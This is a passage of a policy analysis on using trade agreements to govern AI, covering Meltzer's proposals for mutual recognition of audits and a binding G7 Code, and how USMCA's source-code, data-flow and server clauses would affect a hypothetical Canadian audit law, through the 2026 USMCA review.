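A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) may be the most practical of Meltzer's ideas, because countries can accept each other's audits without having the same law. Chile and Singapore would first agree on which organisations could conduct audits and what an audit report must contain. An approved auditor in Singapore would then test the hiring tool against Chile's rule, and Chile would accept the report. Without the MRA, the vendor might have to hire an auditor in Chile to repeat the work.

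The WTO cites a 2023 study by Cernat in which MRAs tended to raise the value of exports by 15 to 40 per cent. That is a reason to take the idea seriously, but auditing a hiring tool differs from testing a machine such as a toaster, which works much the same in both countries. A tool that ranks applicants may treat Chilean applicants differently from Singaporean ones, so the auditor would need Chilean data. The vendor might also have to repeat the audit after each major update.

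Many such tools also rely on a general-purpose model from another company. Meltzer suggested that auditors might need to examine the developer's organisation, the model and its data, and the final application. If the model came from an American developer, an MRA between Chile and Singapore would not give the auditor access to it. The vendor would have to arrange access by contract, or the auditor would have to judge the tool mainly by its results.

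The standards articles in existing agreements already point in this direction, but none of them creates an MRA for AI.

### Government purchasing and the G7 Code

Meltzer also wanted governments to commit to basing AI procurement contracts on international standards and treating foreign suppliers equally. If Chile's civil service wanted the hiring tool, the vendor would have to meet those standards to win the contract, and it would probably sell the same version to private employers. This would fill a gap, since DEPA's AI article does not cover government purchases. But a vendor with no interest in public contracts could ignore the standards.

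Meltzer's most ambitious idea was to use trade agreements to turn the disclosure and information-sharing steps in the G7's code of conduct into binding commitments. The code, published in October 2023, is for organisations that develop advanced AI. It builds on voluntary commitments that large technology companies made at the White House that July, including promises to disclose their safety procedures and share information about emerging risks. Meltzer recognised that countries would also have to agree on what developers must report and in what form.

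A treaty binds governments, so each party would need a domestic law or another way to make companies comply. In the hiring example, the main duty would fall on the developer of the underlying model rather than on the Singaporean vendor. The vendor and Chile's regulator could use the published test results, but would learn little from them about how the finished tool treats Chilean applicants.

### Which forums are still working?

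The method depends on the forums producing rules worth putting into treaties. Meltzer considered the G7 the most likely place for effective talks on AI, but thought the US–EU Trade and Technology Council might move faster because it had only two sides. The council had produced a shared list of 65 AI terms by May 2023, but it appears to have held no ministerial meeting since April 2024. The G7 still meets, but Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* describes it as paralysed by uncertainty over relations between the United States, Russia and Europe.

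The OECD and the standards bodies have held up better. ISO and the IEC have published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations should manage AI, and presented it to the TBT Committee in June 2024. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the OECD, the WTO and the African Union, and found that the bodies were arriving at similar priorities for governing AI, although the researchers had expected fragmentation. This is encouraging for Meltzer's first tier, but agreeing on priorities is much easier than agreeing on a standard that an auditor can apply.

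Some countries don't belong to the most important forums. None of DEPA's five members is in the G7, for example, so if they made the G7's code binding, they would be adopting rules that other countries had written.

### The most capable models

Meltzer's report excludes alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, especially for systems with superhuman abilities. It also leaves out national security uses of AI and related cybersecurity problems. Meltzer excluded these risks because other forums were discussing them and because trade agreements, the G7 and the US–EU council might be ill suited to addressing them.

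His mechanisms could still help a little with the most capable models. If the G7 Code became binding, governments would learn more about how developers test their systems. Countries that lack the expertise to test a model could use an MRA to rely on another country's evaluation. Common reporting formats would make it easier to compare different developers' tests.

The main obstacle is that the strongest models come mostly from American companies, followed by Chinese ones. The United States is not a party to DEPA or to any of the six later agreements compared earlier, and China has only applied to join DEPA. If Chile and Singapore made the G7 Code binding between themselves, they could refuse to let an American developer sell to their residents until it published its test results. The developer might comply to keep those customers, or it might withdraw the product. Neither government could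 make it train its models differently in California. And if the company used a dangerous model only inside its own offices, they would have no trade to restrict.

Even if the United States joined, a duty to base AI regulation on standards would have no effect where no regulation existed. As of October 2025, Faveri and colleagues found no US federal law or regulation that applied to systems such as large language models. Trade disputes also usually begin when an exporter thinks a foreign rule is too strict, whereas the worry about advanced AI is often that the developer's home country regulates too little.

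Negotiators can design treaties to deal with weak enforcement at home. For example, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a rapid response mechanism for complaints about workers' rights at individual factories. Meltzer did not propose an AI equivalent. One that covered frontier developers would need their home governments' consent and inspectors with access to the models. It would also have to work much faster than an ordinary trade dispute, which could take nine or ten months to produce a ruling under DEPA. The usual penalty, suspending trade benefits, would come after the harm.

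### Later supporters and doubters

Kushe and Mugdha, two lawyers writing in December 2025, went further than Meltzer and called FTAs the only viable way to harmonise AI regulation at present. They argued that a global AI treaty is improbable because the United States, the EU and China take such different approaches. Their proposals are more specific than his on some points. Each agreement would define terms such as "high-risk AI system" in an annex that a joint committee could update. "Shall endeavour" clauses would come with a timetable for becoming binding. A standing committee could interpret the rules and conduct joint audits, and parties would notify each other of AI safety incidents that might cross borders.

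Incident notification may be the best of these ideas for advanced AI, because governments can warn each other about a failure without agreeing on what counts as fair. It would still need the countries where developers are based to take part. The claim that FTAs are the only viable route is too strong, given the work of the TBT Committee and the standards bodies. ESCAP staff members Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval make a more modest claim in *How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*, calling trade agreements a promising avenue for cooperation on AI safety.

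The most developed objection predates Meltzer's report. *Trade Law in a Data-Driven Economy* (2021), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, argues that traditional trade agreements are not the best place for regulatory agreements and that countries benefit from trying different rules. If every country relies on the same system, they all fail when it does. In the 2008 financial crisis, for example, China's banks were less exposed to the American mortgage market, and its economy could keep buying other countries' exports. AI audits could fail in the same way. If every country accepted one test for dangerous capabilities and the test missed a danger, no regulator would notice.

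The chapter would leave potentially catastrophic cybersecurity risks mainly to national regulators and security specialists. It accepts that trade agreements can refer to standards written elsewhere, as Meltzer proposes, provided governments may depart from them for legitimate reasons. The disagreement is mostly about how uniform rules should be while regulators are still learning. The chapter has the better argument for severe and poorly understood risks, while Meltzer's approach makes more sense for routine matters such as the format of an audit report.

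Timing is another objection. Some of the academics surveyed by the WTO thought AI was ready for discussion but perhaps not yet "treaty-ready". Treaties are slow to amend, and descriptions of AI can quickly become outdated, as Meltzer's own examples from early 2023 show. Kushe and Mugdha's updatable annex would help with definitions but would not settle disputes over what the law should require.

There is also political resistance. The Financial Times' *Why AI and data might not belong in trade deals* (2023) appeared the same month as Meltzer's report, soon after the United States put the right to regulate ahead of free data flows in WTO talks. *No, Debates over Artificial Intelligence Regulation Do Not Preclude Digital Trade Rules*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued instead that unsettled questions about AI were no reason to stop negotiating.

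So far, governments have rarely made the binding commitments on AI governance that Meltzer wanted. Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, scored 16 agreements involving 50 countries on how prominent and binding their AI-relevant provisions were. They found that a small group of countries wrote the templates and most others followed them. Meltzer also supported the two kinds of provisions that were most often binding, those on cross-border data flows and on where companies may keep their computers.

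## Do the binding rules in trade agreements restrict AI regulation?

The AI articles in digital trade agreements mostly commit governments only to making an effort, but other clauses forbid specific measures. The clauses that matter most to AI regulators concern source code, data flows and the location of servers. They rarely mention AI but apply to AI companies as they do to others. Critics argue that these clauses stop governments from inspecting AI systems, while supporters reply that the exceptions leave enough room for regulation.

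The best-known versions are in the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA, or CUSMA in Canada), a free trade agreement that took effect in 2020. Its digital trade chapter, which the US International Trade Administration published as *Digital Trade* (2023), has no article on AI.

### What the clauses forbid

Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write to make software work. Under the source-code clause in USMCA (Article 19.16), a government may not require access to source code, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

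The ban protects only software owned by a person or company from another member country. The United States may demand an American developer's code as a condition of sale, but Canada may not. Since the leading AI developers in North America are mostly American, the clause limits Canada and Mexico much more than it limits the United States.

Regulators and courts can still require a company to hand over code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". They must protect the code against unauthorised disclosure, and a footnote preserves its status as a trade secret.

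Article 19.11 bars governments from restricting cross-border data transfers that a company needs for its business. It makes an exception for restrictions that are necessary for a legitimate public policy objective and are not disguised barriers to trade. If Canada banned hospitals from sending patients' scans abroad to train AI models, it could cite privacy as its objective. But under a footnote, the exception does not cover a rule that treats transfers differently solely because they cross a border and so puts foreign suppliers at a disadvantage. Canada would be safer with a rule that limited the sharing of scans with any outside company, Canadian or foreign.

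The rule on servers, Article 19.12, is stricter. A government may not require a company to use or locate servers in its territory as a condition for doing business there, and the article has no public-policy exception. If Canada required high-risk AI systems to run on Canadian servers so that inspectors could reach them, it would breach the article unless one of the agreement's general exceptions applied.

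None of these rules applies to government procurement. A health ministry that buys an AI system can ask for its code and require local servers, even though a regulator could not impose the same terms on private hospitals. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, complains in *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* that all three USMCA governments already impose domestic storage requirements and can use this exemption to apply them broadly. It wants to narrow the exemption to sensitive information such as classified data.

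### An audit law for high-risk AI

Suppose Canada passes a law requiring all developers of high-risk AI systems to give an approved auditor access to their source code and models before sale. An American company sells software that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first, and the United States challenges the law. Canada cannot defend the law by saying that Canadian developers face the same duty, because Article 19.16 is not a rule about equal treatment.

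The ban plainly covers the demand for source code, but it is less clear whether it covers the demand for the model. A modern AI model's behavior depends largely on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Programmers do not write them, and developers usually store them separately from the code. The chapter does not define source code, but it defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", and the United States could argue that the weights determine those steps. However, the clause protects only algorithms "expressed in that source code", a phrase that does not easily cover weights, so Canada would probably win on this point.

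The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology industry group whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, has asked for a new rule against demands for model weights. It might only want to remove doubt, but it would have little reason to ask if Article 19.16 clearly covered weights.

Canada would then argue that each audit is a "specific" inspection or examination, since the auditor looks at one named product. Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School writing in Policy Options in 2026, reads the exception as letting regulators see code only after harm has occurred and someone has complained. That reading is too narrow, as the treaty article does not mention harm or complaints, and officials often inspect things before anything has gone wrong. Canada's argument is still weak, because if an audit that every product must pass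 before sale counted as specific, the exception would allow the conditions of sale that the article's first paragraph forbids. Canada would have a much better case if its regulator chose individual systems to examine and gave reasons for each choice.

Using private auditors raises another problem, because the exception lets a government require a company to show its code "to the regulatory body", and a private firm may not count as one. Canada might have to bring the auditors into a public agency or formally delegate powers to them.

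Canada's last defence would be the agreement's general exceptions, in Article 32.1. These are taken from the WTO's services agreement and allow measures necessary to protect public morals, public order or health, or to enforce other lawful rules. The hospital software affects patients' health, so Canada could show that its law serves one of these purposes, but showing that the law is necessary would be harder. WTO tribunals, whose approach a USMCA panel would probably follow, ask whether a less restrictive measure would have achieved the same goal. The United States would propose that Canada test the software on past patients' records, demand documentation, and read the code only if those tests raised concerns. Canada would need evidence that these methods miss dangerous faults. It might have such evidence for medical software, but the law covers every high-risk system, including tools for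 hiring and lending.

The law as written would therefore probably fail, at least in its demand for code. Canada could keep most of the law's benefits by requiring access to the weights, tests of the finished system, and code inspections for systems the regulator selects. Many audits don't need code. For example, an auditor can check a hiring tool for bias by comparing how often it shortlists men and women.

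No tribunal has settled these questions. A witness told Canada's Parliament that the clause made access to code "difficult or potentially impossible", but added that nobody had tested it yet (openparliament.ca).

### Other ways to write the clause

The same audit law would be much more likely to comply with the EU–Singapore agreement. Article 11, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, starts with a similar ban on demands for source code but does not mention algorithms. Its exception is far wider. Authorities may require access "either prior to or following" sale to enforce laws that pursue legitimate public policy objectives, which can include safe and trustworthy AI. The exception does not contain the word "specific", and it extends to conformity assessment bodies, including private ones that exercise delegated public powers.

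| Question | USMCA | EU–Singapore | WTO e-commerce agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it ban demands for source code? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the ban cover algorithms? | Yes, if expressed in the source code | Not mentioned | No ban |
| Can authorities inspect code before sale? | Only for a "specific" inspection or similar purpose | Yes, to enforce laws with legitimate objectives | No ban to limit them |
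| Can private auditors see the code? | Unclear | Yes, if they exercise delegated powers | No ban to limit them |
| Does it protect data flows? | Yes, with a public-policy exception | Yes, with a public-policy exception | No |
| Does it ban requirements to use local servers? | Yes, with only general exceptions | Yes, for processing data, with a public-policy exception | No |

The agreement between the EU and Singapore still bars a government from demanding source code in order to pass it to a local competitor. It shows that negotiators can protect trade secrets without giving up inspections before sale.

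DEPA has rules on data flows and servers but no source-code clause. It is not yet clear whether the ASEAN agreement or the new EU–Canada agreement has one.

### The pre-emption objection

Critics object to how trade agreements are negotiated as well as to individual clauses. The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation critical of large technology companies, argued in 2023 that trade agreements could block AI regulation before legislatures had debated it. Governments negotiate these agreements in secret, which gives well-connected companies more influence than the public. Work on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade deal among Pacific countries that supplied the model for USMCA's digital rules, began in 2008, but its digital chapter became public only shortly before the signing in 2016.

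A treaty commitment is also harder to undo than an ordinary law, because a new parliament can repeal a statute on its own but needs the other members' consent to amend a treaty. A government that fears a trade dispute might drop a planned rule without anyone noticing. This is plausible but very hard to measure.

AI Now was especially worried about limits on continuous monitoring of AI systems, because an exception for specific investigations does not cover such monitoring. It also reported a concern that the broad definition of "algorithm" could stop regulators from demanding even a description of how a system works, such as for a public register. This concern is reasonable but may not be correct. A general summary of a system's purpose and training data does not reveal a sequence of steps, though a detailed account of how it calculates a score might.

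South Korea is the clearest example of companies using trade rules against technology regulation. When it planned a law on app stores in 2021, Apple and Google complained that the law discriminated against American firms. According to AI Now, this was not a credible legal threat, because South Korea's trade agreement with the United States lacked the broad non-discrimination clause found in USMCA. South Korea passed the law, which shows that governments can resist such arguments, but the episode also shows that companies will raise them even when the trade agreement doesn't support them.

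Supporters of the clauses reply that governments remain free to regulate. Claude Barfield argued in an AEI article that USMCA's public-policy exception gives governments "full authority to intervene". He also pointed out that the Biden administration had written its executive order on AI without fear of a challenge under the agreement. Barfield overstates the exception, which is part of the article on data flows and includes a necessity test, while the articles on source code and servers have no equivalent. The executive order proves little, because the source-code clause does not protect American companies from their own government.

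The stronger argument for the clauses is that they prevent abuse. A government could demand a company's source code in the name of safety and give it to a domestic rival, and AI Now acknowledges that past Chinese practices were the main source of this fear. Meltzer supported binding rules on data flows and servers, and ITIF values the source-code clause because it protects against forced disclosure. *Reinforce, Don't Reopen*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, calls the rules on data and code the legal backbone of North America's digital economy.

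Neither think tank gives an example of Canada or Mexico demanding source code. CSIS does describe a Mexican tax rule, in force since April 2026, that gives the authorities permanent, real-time access to digital platforms' data, without published safeguards or independent oversight. The rule covers data, not code, but it makes the fear of excessive government demands easier to understand.

Critics are right that USMCA impedes routine code inspections before sale, but most AI rules do not need such inspections, as the defenders argue. Adding the EU–Singapore exception to USMCA would remove much of the conflict. Rahimian Bajgiran proposes a similar change, which would let labour and consumer regulators audit defined categories of algorithmic systems on a regular schedule, without first suspecting a violation.

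### The American reversal and the WTO agreement

The United States promoted these clauses for years, but in October 2023 the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, withdrew American support for binding rules on data flows, servers and source code in the WTO's e-commerce talks. She first said that governments needed "policy space" as technology changed. Later she gave AI as a reason, warning that a few dominant companies had amassed huge amounts of data and that algorithms could perpetuate human biases.

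Barfield called this a pretext for satisfying the left wing of the Democratic Party. He noted that when the United States declined to endorse a draft of the WTO agreement in 2024, it raised concerns about privacy and national security but not AI. This suggests that AI was not the only reason for the reversal, and perhaps not the main one.

The other negotiators finished without the United States, although the first Trump administration had pressed for the talks in 2017 (Kanth, *MC14*, 2026). The final text, attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), covers electronic signatures, consumer protection and customs duties, among other matters, and requires each party to have a legal framework for personal data. It has no AI article and none of the three disputed clauses, so a country could adopt the Canadian audit law without breaching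 a source-code ban in this agreement. Its backers include China, the EU and Singapore, whose approaches to data differ widely.

The E-Commerce Agreement is not yet in force. Its participants asked the WTO twice in 2025 to add it to the organisation's rulebook, but did not get the required consensus. At a ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026, they decided to go ahead without it. The agreement will take effect among those that accept it once 45 have done so, which they hope to achieve by mid-2027, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*.

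The United States still objects, and in October it criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to hold the acceptance documents of the 67 participants, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The United States argues that she has no authority to do so while the agreement remains outside the WTO rulebook, and the EU disagrees. The United States has not rejected every digital trade rule, however. In April 2026 it joined 22 other countries in pledging not to impose customs duties on electronic commerce among themselves, as Reuters reported in *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026).

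### The 2026 review of USMCA

USMCA requires its members to review the agreement after six years, which gave companies a chance to ask for AI rules. The US Trade Representative opened a public consultation in September 2025. Public Citizen, an American consumer group that opposes the current digital rules, examined the industry's submissions in *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review*. It found that nearly every major industry group wanted to keep the digital chapter intact, and many wanted to extend it to AI.

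The CCIA made the request that matters most to AI regulators, a ban on requiring developers to disclose model weights as a condition of market access. Other groups wanted governments to prefer voluntary, industry-led standards, and some wanted explicit permission to train models on copyrighted material.

Public Citizen objected that auditors may need the weights to find security flaws, verify safety claims or detect dangerous behaviour. Developers have a serious reason to resist sharing them, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model without paying to train it. But a ban on all demands for the weights would also rule out audits under strict security, such as an inspection on the developer's own premises. It would remove Canada's main remaining option in the audit example.

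The proposed annex may not prevent Canada from copying the EU's documentation requirements or Britain's testing of models before release, although Rahimian Bajgiran warned that it would. The EU asks developers of high-risk systems for information about training data and design choices, which they can provide without handing over model weights. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models largely by agreement with developers, and a ban on compulsory disclosure would not affect such agreements.

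The US government has not publicly adopted the CCIA's request. In March 2026 the Trade Representative's annual report on foreign trade barriers named Canada's plans for a "sovereign cloud" (computing services under Canadian control). Six days later Jamieson Greer, Tai's successor as Trade Representative, signalled that Canadian digital measures would be a priority in the review. Rahimian Bajgiran saw these events as proof that industry requests become American policy within months, but they concern cloud services rather than AI audits. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in any published government text. It lists a side letter on source code and model weights only as a possibility.

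CSIS, a think tank, proposes not reopening the digital chapter and instead adding a side letter with common definitions of AI risk, mutual recognition of safety standards and a permanent working group. This would help regulators work together but keep the present limits on code inspections. ITIF, another think tank, proposes turning the chapter into one on the "digital economy and security", covering AI and the alignment of export controls.

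On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the agreement for another 16 years, citing its "shortcomings", as Van Dyk (2026) reported in *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*. The existing rules remain in force until 2036, and the three governments will review the agreement every year. Digital trade does not appear to be the main topic of the talks. Xinhua's *Mexico, U.S. remain at odds over trilateral trade agreement* (2026) reports that Mexico's economy minister named rules on the origin of goods and a new chapter on economic security, covering strategic minerals and supply chains.

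The governments had not agreed on a renewal by 18 November, when Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, met President Trump at a summit in China. Carney described their negotiations as "two steps forward, one step back", according to *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026).

American pressure on Canada comes from tariff threats as well as the treaty's wording. Canada withdrew its digital services tax because of such threats, without any ruling that the tax broke USMCA. Mendoza (2026) reported in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* that by November the United States was charging 50 per cent tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods. Even a well-drafted exception for AI audits might not protect Canada from similar threats.

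Canada also has little AI law of its own to defend. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, and as of spring 2026 no replacement was in force. If Canada now accepted a ban on demanding model weights, it would give up that power before Parliament had decided whether auditors need it.
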